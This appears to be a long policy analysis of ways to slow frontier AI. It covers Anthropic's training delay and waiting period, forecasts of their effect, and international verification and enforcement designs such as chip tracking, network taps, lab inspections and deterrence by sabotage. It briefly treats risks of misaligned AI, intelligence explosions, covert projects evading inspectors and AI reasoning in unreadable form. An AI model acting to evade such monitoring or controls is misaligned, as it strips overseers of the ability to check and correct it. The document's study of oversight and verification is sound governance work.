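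Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. This would give people time to study each model before it is used to build the next. Amodei compares the speed limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for work on alignment and security.

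The company also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will postpone it again if its safety work is not far enough along. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic is using the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It has also set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Before adopting a major new training method, it now assesses whether the method would make models harder to monitor.

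Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A pause in releases limits misuse by customers but does not by itself stop a company from using a new model internally to build a better one.

### How six weeks can become three days

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

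The gap arises because Anthropic delayed one training run and did not stop its research. Its staff can still design better training methods, run smaller experiments and use existing models to do both faster. A run that starts in January can include what they learn in the meantime. The company loses the help that the new model would have given to research during the six weeks. If that model would have made research 6% faster, having it 42 days late loses 6% of 42 days' work, or about two and a half days. The project's own model is far more detailed, but this arithmetic shows how a long delay to one input can barely affect the final date.

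According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay, though far from all of it. If the forecasters are right, it makes up for more than 90% of the delay. Amodei's "very substantial" could still accurately describe the commercial cost, since a product that arrives six weeks late can lose customers to a rival only a few months behind.

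A waiting period does more, because it applies to each new model and so holds back the models that speed up research the most. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate how long it would delay superintelligence. Their figures are close to Lifland's, but they used the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

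| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90 days | About 2 months | About 5 months | Not given |

Lifland gives a single range of estimated delays for waits of 60 to 90 days, and the table uses one end for each case. The estimates generously assume that a company applies the wait to every small improvement. The delays stay short because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one on hold.

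These figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts, but even a delay several times as long would fall short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Lifland and colleagues also expect AI to fully automate AI research in 2027 unless someone slows it substantially, which leaves little time for small delays to add up. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day rule to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

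The estimate measures when dangerous capabilities arrive, but not how well prepared the company will be. Having a hundred more people working on safety and a model that is harder to steal could lower the risk even if the date did not move. In terms of Carlsmith's model, the delay may do more to extend Anthropic's safety range than to hold back its frontier.

### Objections and replies

Outsiders cannot audit the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research, which the 14-day rule permits, and what counts as capabilities research, which the rule forbids. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic moved something, because its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, already mentioned a delay of more than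 a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Evaluators with full access could verify the dates and inspect how new models are used, so the limits on their access are a serious weakness.

A second complaint is that pacing serves the company's interest. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before the essay, and rose 15.9% on the day the essay appeared. Some of that rise may have come from index funds that had to buy the stock. Anthropic had also kept releasing new models, in September and on 9 November. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulating frontier labs lets established companies with many lawyers write the rules and shut out newcomers. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his further objection that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulators in check.

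A delay still slows development if the company profits from it, and game theory suggests that restraint lasts longer when it benefits the company. Amodei's proposals would also leave Anthropic exposed in some respects, since states could still pass stricter laws and companies would remain liable for harm even if they had complied with the legislation. The charge of self-interest has more force as a warning about the future. If Anthropic slows only when it gives up little by doing so, its record so far is weak evidence of what it would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

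Meanwhile, competitors kept going. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had spoken in September of early signs of recursive self-improvement. A law covering every US developer would answer the objection in Google's case.

China is a separate problem, but perhaps a smaller one than it first appears. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to copy. By this reasoning, limits on compute or on automated research would cost the United States part of its lead but probably not all of it. The argument supports a moderate slowdown but not one of many years, because Chinese labs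 would eventually catch up on their own.

Antitrust law may prevent the companies from closing these gaps among themselves. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a pact to hold back better models could look like such an agreement even if the motive were safety. Amodei says only that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A company can delay its own training run without consulting anyone, so the problem mainly affects shared thresholds, which most require companies to act together. Legislation could remove the problem by imposing the limit directly.

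### How close this comes to an intermediate state

Anthropic's and OpenAI's pauses were not intermediate states, since other developers kept going and each company could resume at will. A legal waiting period would be harder to abandon and would bind domestic rivals equally, but at 60 to 90 days it would delay superintelligence only by months. It could do more if the agency used its power to lengthen the wait. Lifland would prefer to cap the compute that companies use for AI research, which would restrict the work that continues during a training delay.

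Pachocki's thresholds would create a kind of intermediate state, in which developers stop at a known level of capability and continue only after reaching a safety milestone chosen in advance. If every leading developer joined and outsiders could measure the models, the arrangement could hold for as long as the safety work took. At the end of November 2026, it had no agreed limit, no penalty for crossing one and no way to bring in a developer that refused to join. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore thinks companies and domestic law cannot do it without an international agreement.

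## How states could verify and enforce a slowdown

An international slowdown would have to work between governments that expect each other to cheat. Each would need to know how many AI chips its rivals have and what those chips are computing, and each would need a credible response to a breach.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out MIRI's draft treaty for a worldwide halt, led by the United States and China, that could last for decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, recommends a looser arrangement. Under its "Plan A", the two countries pause, then resume development together, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies instead on deterrence and describes a standoff like Barnett and Scher's Threat of Sabotage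 scenario. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

| | MIRI's draft agreement | Plan A | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Size of training runs | Capability, under a ceiling that rises over time | Whatever a rival will tolerate |
| Location of chips | Monitored facilities | Jointly inspected data centres | Wherever their owners choose |
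| New methods | Mostly banned | Open to everyone | Unrestricted |
| Response to a breach | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | Destruction of new data centres | Sabotage, then force |

### Why chips are easier to control than methods

Developers make AI more capable by using more compute and by finding better methods. A method is an idea that one researcher can carry across a border, so no inspector can show that a country lacks it. Chips are easier to track because they use electricity, give off heat and leave sales records. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), inspectors can also measure computing power in agreed units, and only a few companies have large amounts of it.

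Even fewer companies make the chips. NVIDIA designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors they contain, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. China has a growing chip industry, but Scher and colleagues think a secret supply chain would be hard to build.

Phones and home computers are a poor substitute for AI chips. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised training run reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips. *Plan A* estimates that training a single frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers.

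Limits on chips gradually become less effective as AI methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, about two and a half years from now, one chip could do what takes 16 today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of compute by itself. A limit on chips therefore also needs a policy on research, and MIRI's draft and Plan A take opposite approaches.

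### Where to set the limit

MIRI's draft agreement measures a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a little less than developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Further training of models that predate the agreement would be capped at 10²³ FLOP, because 50 to 100 of them had already passed the main threshold by mid-2025 and anyone can download many of them.

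To get approval for a medium-sized run, a developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing, and the run could use only methods from an approved list. People could keep using existing AI, and the draft allows for exceptions such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

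Plan A also begins with a halt. Both countries declare their data centres, and the whole world stops training new models while the two governments negotiate. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, companies start training again in the early 2030s, in inspected data centres and under a ceiling on capability. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as able as the most brilliant people and use it to work on alignment before going further.

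The scenario calls the alternative, a full halt, "Plan S". It argues that Plan S is better if the agreement is stable and more capable AI would add more danger than help with safety research. It favours Plan A because even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within about a decade and restart the race. It also argues that the best versions of Plan S would resume development after several years of preparation, which makes the two plans more alike than they first appear.

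A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the project's announcement on the Alignment Forum, criticised Plan S for letting chip factories keep growing. If the halt ended, the world would have far more compute than before, and AI could advance much faster. The commenter would shrink chip production and ban research into more efficient chips. MIRI's draft includes such a research ban and would let the United States and China cap yearly production, which makes it a more robust full halt than Plan S.

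Plan A gives inspectors a harder job than MIRI's draft does, because it limits a model's abilities rather than the number of operations used to train it. Inspectors can estimate the operations in a training run before it starts, but they can measure a model's abilities only once it exists. A mistake about the ability ceiling could leave them with a model that is already too capable.

### Finding the chips

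New chips are the easiest to track. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell these chips to countries outside the agreement, which would give those countries a reason to join. Plan A has a similar system, in which factories sell only to licensed customers and both governments send auditors.

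Taiwan's disputed status makes its participation awkward, but there is a precedent. Taiwan does not belong to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Under MIRI's draft, each country would have 120 days to place every existing cluster more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their current owners. Smaller clusters above the limit would move to shared sites, and their owners would use them remotely.

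Scher and colleagues expect the search to go as follows:

| Size of cluster (in H100s) | Time it needs to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When authorities should find it | Most useful evidence for foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellite images, power use, sales records |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellite images, power use, sales records |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, site visits, whistleblowers |
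| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Sales records, site visits, whistleblowers |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, black-market intelligence, whistleblowers |

Authorities would find clusters of each size, except the very largest, at about the time those clusters could finish a banned run. The smallest clusters would take far longer than 120 days to find, so the treaty's search plan would not meet its own deadline.

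A government that hides its own chips is a more serious problem than a company that fails to register them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the country's total as an unanswered question. Chips can disappear from American view on this scale when the receiving country does not want to find them. Under an agreement, China would have to open some of its sales records and admit inspectors, which should narrow the range considerably.

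Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, but the remainder could still be large. If a country owned the equivalent of two million H100s and hid 1.5% of them, it would have 30,000 hidden, enough to pass MIRI's limit in about nine hours. A run a hundred times that limit would take 39 days. *Plan A* estimates that such a covert project would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, but *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about covert projects.

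### Checking what the chips compute

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one (inference). A simple approach is to restrict the connections between racks of chips. Large-scale training requires racks to exchange enormous amounts of data, while a model in use mostly receives and sends text. Plan A proposes removing the fast network between racks, and inspectors could also cap the traffic on the slower one. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and each takes up one byte. With a cap of 10 megabytes a second, a full set of changes to the model would take about 28 hours to leave a rack.

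Some newer training methods need far less communication. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, was trained by compressing its updates 146-fold and sending them only once every 30 steps. If this worked for a trillion parameters and each step took ten seconds, the same cap would make training only about ten times slower. MIRI's draft would ban research into such methods for that reason.

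Inspectors could also check the computations themselves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a device that copies all traffic into and out of a data centre and converts it into hashes, short codes that can later be used to check a record but don't reveal its contents. The operator must later show that its declared work matches the hashes. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, inspectors choose records at random and rerun the computations on machines with no outside connection. If they rerun 1% of the records, an operator with 100 false records has a 37% chance of escaping detection, and one with 500 has a chance below 1%.

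Under this design, neither country has to trust chips made by the other, as *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains. The post also warns that totals, such as the number of operations used in training, reveal too little about what a developer is doing. But detailed checks can expose a company's methods and its customers' data. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, would avoid that exposure, but in small tests they have taken more than a million times as long as the computation itself.

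| Tool | Purpose | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, power data and sales records | Finding large clusters | Ready now |
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Confirming what hardware is present | Ready now, and routine at nuclear sites |
| Companies' internal logs | Showing what staff and AI agents are working on | Ready now, if companies give access |
| Slower connections between racks | Making training impractical | Simple to install, but uncertain against newer methods |
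| Network taps and sampled reruns | Confirming declared work | Prototypes |
| Provable erasure of memory | Removing the results of hidden training | Early tests, with poor results so far |
| Tamper-resistant controls on chips | Remote checks and shutdown | Two to five more years of research |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Checking work without revealing secrets | Much too slow for large models |

Alexander expects the technology for monitoring data centres to be ready in one to two years, but the engineering is not yet on that schedule. According to the documentation for *Fides*, an open-source test version of a network tap, the hardware firm Amodo Design assessed 17 pieces of work that the approach needs. Four were active, six had not started and seven were not on track. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists basic problems that remain unsolved, such as whether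 an optical signal needs amplifying after a tap splits it. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo also asks companies and governments to decide which claims matter most, since some tools can check only one kind of claim.

### Inspectors inside the labs

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments need not wait for these tools. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", an idea Hendrycks suggested, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would question staff, examine hardware, and read messages, code and records of computing jobs. Many companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so much of the evidence exists.

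Human inspectors could enforce rules that a count of operations can't capture. Such rules could limit how long AI agents work unsupervised, stop AI from launching training runs, or block a model that gained too much ability late in training. They matter more now than when MIRI wrote its draft. Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because, in August 2025, running existing models did not obviously speed up AI research much. AI now speeds up that research considerably, as METR found at Anthropic. An agreement today would therefore have to examine how existing models are used as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Scher and colleagues had warned that this would be more invasive.

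The main objection to inspections is that they would expose secrets. Companies already withhold some material from the evaluators they invite, and they would be much less willing to admit a rival government's inspectors. AI Frontiers replies that the secrets are already easy to steal, so openness would give away little. This is only partly convincing, because Chinese labs still trail American ones, so some secrets or other advantages evidently hold. Full inspection would probably give away part of the American lead, which makes it a concession by the United States and an attraction for China. It would also miss any laboratory that neither country had declared.

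### Banning research or publishing it

MIRI's draft would ban or closely supervise research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on decentralised training, chip manufacturing and more efficient chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

The ban would be easier to enforce against companies than against individuals. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could receive asylum. The draft also cites a programme that kept Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs after the Cold War. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences,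 and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed.

Plan A would instead make research public. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the scenario's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, describes "total research transparency". Data centres that train frontier models would publish their designs, training methods and alignment techniques, while those that serve customers would stay private. Companies would have less reason to look for breakthroughs because competitors could copy them immediately, and outsiders could object to dangerous work early. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would stay secret because publishing them would let a covert project build on them and let anyone remove the model's safeguards.

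Commenters on the Alignment Forum announcement raised several objections. Published methods might make models that people have already downloaded much more dangerous, and nobody could make those methods secret again. Companies could still profit from being first, so research might slow less than Plan A predicts. Transparency would also let anyone with hidden chips use the world's best methods without doing the research. Plan A therefore depends more than MIRI's draft does on finding nearly all the chips. Its advantage is that governments would not have to police what thousands of people think about.

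### Responding to a breach

Under MIRI's draft, a country accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If suspicion remains, the Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. These inspections are limited to 20 per country each year.

The Council would begin with only two members, the United States and China. As drafted, it could order an inspection only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The other could still use its intelligence agencies and treat the refusal as evidence, but the procedure is weakest when one member accuses the other, which is the most important kind of dispute. Denying the accused country a vote would fix this, although both governments might refuse to sign an agreement with that rule.

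The draft's penalties begin with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort, a country could sabotage a dangerous project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. It would have to explain the action publicly and stop once the danger had passed, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack and the June 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme as precedents. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large clusters.

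Threats to enforce a slowdown would be more credible against a small state than against a nuclear power. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. An attack on American or Chinese soil could start a far worse war than an attack on Iran.

To avoid that danger, Plan A proposes that China build its new data centres in Canada and the United States build its new ones in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to take the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its chips rather than lose them. The roles would be reversed in Mongolia. Each country might also hold a switch that could disable the other's new chips. Plan A calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". It would leave both sides with roughly the chips they had before the deal, so neither could use the slowdown to prepare for a race.

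Such a drastic penalty is a poor way to settle ordinary disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns continually from small amounts of data, and governments disagree about whether to allow it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such conflicts short of destroying the compute. MIRI's timetable for complaints would provide much of that procedure. The two designs could also share penalties, since Scher and colleagues list shutdown switches and foreign data centres as optional additions to their draft.

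### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states would sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence even without a treaty. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. A state that expects its rival to gain overwhelming power has reason to act before that happens. It could begin with spying and covert attacks that degrade training runs, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to physical strikes. If every state expects this response, none gains by racing ahead.

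Under the proposal, states would still cooperate to some extent by making clear what would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities and allowing some inspection, so that a misunderstanding does not lead to war. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Hendrycks described Plan A's destruction of compute as a special case of the same idea.

A state can threaten sabotage on its own, even against countries that refuse to join a treaty. But the threat weakens as projects become better defended. A government could disconnect its training centre from the internet, put it underground, vet its staff and use AI to find and repair flaws in its software. Cheap, deniable attacks would then be less effective, and the attacker would have to choose between a military strike and doing nothing. The threat of a strike against a nuclear power might not be believable.

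AI Frontiers argues that AI projects are extremely difficult to protect completely against a capable state because they depend on many people, imported hardware and complicated software. An attacker could bribe an insider, corrupt the training data or disrupt the chip supply chain. Sabotage is therefore likely to remain possible for some time, but it may not stop a determined project. Damage to a chip factory affects future chips more than those already installed, and a delayed training run can start again.

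Sabotage therefore works better as a backup to an agreement than as a replacement for one. Inspections can reassure a rival that a well-defended data centre complies with the agreement, whereas MAIM alone gives the rival a reason to attack before the defences are complete.

### The diplomacy so far

The United States and China have begun to discuss these matters, but their talks are far from any of the designs. Before the two countries met in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, urged them to create more time for controls on AI to catch up with its abilities. After the meeting, the US government announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

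Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. In its account, China called for AI to remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

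Military AI is a difficult place to start verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons face severe political obstacles. A promise about human control may still be useful, but countries could not easily check whether others were keeping it. Large data centres would be much easier to inspect.

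MIRI's draft includes a gradual path that fits the present situation better than its full treaty. The two countries would first issue a joint declaration and begin research on verification. They would then open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential information about data centres and give notice of large training runs. They would test inspections and agree on limits only later. The incident channel is part of this early work, but the November guardrails do not even have the text of a joint declaration.

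The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends exchanging methods for testing AI and making it safer, since either country might make the next advance. China has practical experience to offer because its regulators already require companies to register and test models. Such exchanges would build working relationships without giving inspectors any access. The two governments could go further by jointly testing network taps in one data centre that only runs existing models. Cankaya recommends inference-only equipment for the first demonstration. Both governments could then learn whether the tools work before deciding how much AI development to limit.

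## How long a slowdown would hold

A limit that prevents dangerous AI at first may no longer do so ten years later, because chips and unused ideas accumulate, researchers learn to reach the same ability with less compute, and new leaders replace those who signed the agreement.

### The catch-up formula

Suppose an agreement freezes the frontier, and a covert project has a fraction f of the compute that the frontier developers used. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every h months, the project catches up after log₂(1/f) halvings:

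catch-up time = h × log₂(1/f)

A project with one eighth of the frontier's compute, for example, needs three halvings.

The best-known value of h, about eight months, comes from a 2024 analysis by Ho and colleagues of hundreds of language models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) bases its figure of a threefold gain each year on the same analysis. But the analysis covers 2012 to 2023, and later work suggests that progress in those years was slower than that.

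*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more compute small language models needed when algorithmic improvements were removed. Together, the improvements it tested made training less than 10 times more efficient. With others from earlier research included, the total was less than 100 times, compared with Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 times.

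Most of the missing progress came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and from better balancing model size against the amount of training data. Both changes help large models more than small ones. In the experiments, a transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360 times.

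That gain over the same 11 years implies a halving time of about 11 months. A gain of less than 100-fold implies a halving time of at least 20 months. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a 2025 argument by Whitfill that bias in the historical data may have inflated Ho and colleagues' total about tenfold. Correcting for that would give a halving time of about 12 months.

| Estimate of progress | Halving time (months) | Catch-up with 10% of frontier compute (months) | With 1.5% (months) | With 1% (months) |
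|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 8 | 27 | 48 | 53 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large models | 11 | 37 | 68 | 75 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | At least 20 | At least 66 | At least 120 | At least 132 |

A state with tens of thousands of hidden chips could train models large enough to benefit from the transformer, so the middle row fits it better than the bottom one, which suits a small group with a few chips. Both rows are based on experiments with models of fewer than 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than today's. They also leave out gains from later training and from letting models reason at length.

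None of these estimates covers 2026, when AI does much of the research. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests a recent doubling in speed. If methods everywhere improved at twice the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a project with 1.5% of the compute would catch up in two years. An agreement that restricted the use of AI for AI research would remove some of that speedup, at least for developers who obeyed it.

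A new American rule allows a rough check on the formula. Since November, suppliers have needed a licence to provide advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China gets about a fifth of its AI compute this way, and a third of the compute it can use to train the most advanced models. It puts the value of the rule at six months of American lead. With h at eight months, the formula gives two and a half to five months. ChinaTalk's figure may be higher because developers also need compute for experiments, so losing it slows their search for better methods.

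### Why Plan A allows a decade

The formula gives four to six years for a covert project with 1.5% of the world's chips. *Introducing Plan A* reports that the AI Futures Project estimates more than a decade for Plan A.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The formula gives the time a cheater would need to match the frontier as it stood when the agreement began. The AI Futures Project estimates the time to an intelligence explosion, a burst of rapid recursive self-improvement that would give the cheater a decisive advantage. In its scenario, the agreement begins about a year before AI can take over the coding at AI companies, so a project that matched the old frontier would still need more progress to reach an intelligence explosion.

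Plan A also assumes slower progress in methods, with regulators holding back new ones and companies making AI more capable mainly by adding chips. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, explains in *Additional research for Plan A* that methods, unlike compute, spread to covert projects. A covert project would have few chips for its own experiments, and it would struggle to get research help from the most capable lawful AI because inspectors would monitor how people used it.

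If regulation doubles the halving time from 8 months to 16, a project with 1.5% of the compute needs eight years to match the old frontier. If an intelligence explosion takes ten times as much compute as the old frontier, the project needs another four and a half years, or twelve and a half in total. At the historical rate of progress, the total is just over six years. The AI Futures Project's own model is more elaborate than this calculation, but any estimate of this kind depends heavily on whether regulators can slow research.

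In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader doubts that AI development could be slowed by more than half. The reader imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper on making its AI smoother to use, after which academics notice that the AI also seems smarter. The responsible American agency has only 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time it makes progress with the Indian regulator, European and American companies have probably copied the method, and nobody thinks the matter is worth a diplomatic crisis. The effective limit on AI capability could rise this way without any government deciding to break the agreement.

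A single discovery could also make the formula useless. Another commenter expects researchers to find and publish a method that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. The Plan A team replies in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that sudden improvements have rarely worked with far less compute than frontier models use. Gundlach and colleagues' results support this reply, since the transformer, the largest improvement they studied, helped small models least. But this evidence is about past methods, and one exception would be enough to defeat a limit on chips.

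The team's best guess is that a covert project has about a 10% chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. The team expects that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, would divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation. Larsen warns that covert projects become much more worrying if the agreement begins after AI has taken over coding. If full automation of AI research comes in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, governments have little time to start an agreement under the conditions the estimate assumes.

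### Chips and ideas in waiting

If a slowdown collapses, the race that follows may be faster than the one it interrupted, which critics of a pause have long called the overhang problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If a three-year pause stopped training but let the supply of chips grow at that rate, the first run afterwards could be 125 times larger than the last one before. If methods also improved threefold a year, they would multiply the effect by 27. Developers would then make in one step a roughly 3,400-fold increase that would otherwise have been spread over three years.

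This jump would return developers roughly to where they would have been without a pause. The pause would still have delayed them, but they would have skipped the intermediate models, whose failures they might have learned from. In practice the jump would probably be smaller, because companies buy chips to build and sell better AI, and a pause on better AI would reduce demand for chips. A cap on chip production would shrink the jump further.

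Plan A deliberately lets chips accumulate. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry tinder. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he calculates that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. On these figures, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

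Ideas would accumulate too. Companies would publish methods that regulators forbade them to use, and a cheater could adopt all of them at once. More companies and countries would also have enough compute to start an intelligence explosion, so each would have reason to fear that another was about to. In a stag hunt, that fear can make the parties race even when all of them would prefer to cooperate.

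Davidson thinks this matters little if an uncontrolled race would almost certainly end in extinction. It matters much more if the risk without Plan A is about 10% and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, because a failed Plan A could then create the danger it was meant to prevent.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that Davidson's speeds are unrealistic. If a researcher has to wait a week for an experiment's result, more chips won't shorten the wait. To compress a year of progress into a day, researchers would have to find a way around nearly every such delay, with no time to check whether it worked. This objection is strongest against the figure for 2040. But governments would have little time to respond even if an explosion took two months instead of two weeks. A better reply to Davidson is that researchers would have learned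 more about alignment by 2040, which could make a fast explosion then less dangerous than a slow one in 2030, depending on how much they had learned when the deal collapsed.

Davidson also doubts that a government would carry out Plan A's threat to destroy a cheater's data centres. The fear of retaliation that stops countries from attacking in nuclear deterrence could here stop a country from enforcing the agreement, since it would lose its own data centres in return. The enforcing country would also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories and robots to prevent it from rebuilding quickly, and by then these might make up most of the economy.

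China would have a further reason to hesitate before punishing an American breach. In 2040 it would have 20% of the world's compute, and the United States would have 35%. The punishment would destroy all chips except those in storage, of which China would have 8% and the United States 80%. China would therefore go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. Its leaders might accept this if they still feared misaligned AI above all, but even a few days of hesitation could be too long.

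Davidson would instead freeze the supply of chips first and let methods improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but they would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built. The drawback is that new methods leak to covert projects. They may also produce AI that reasons in a form people cannot read, although Davidson expects researchers to have to align such systems eventually. Larsen concedes that a version of Plan A that limits compute would be easier to enforce.

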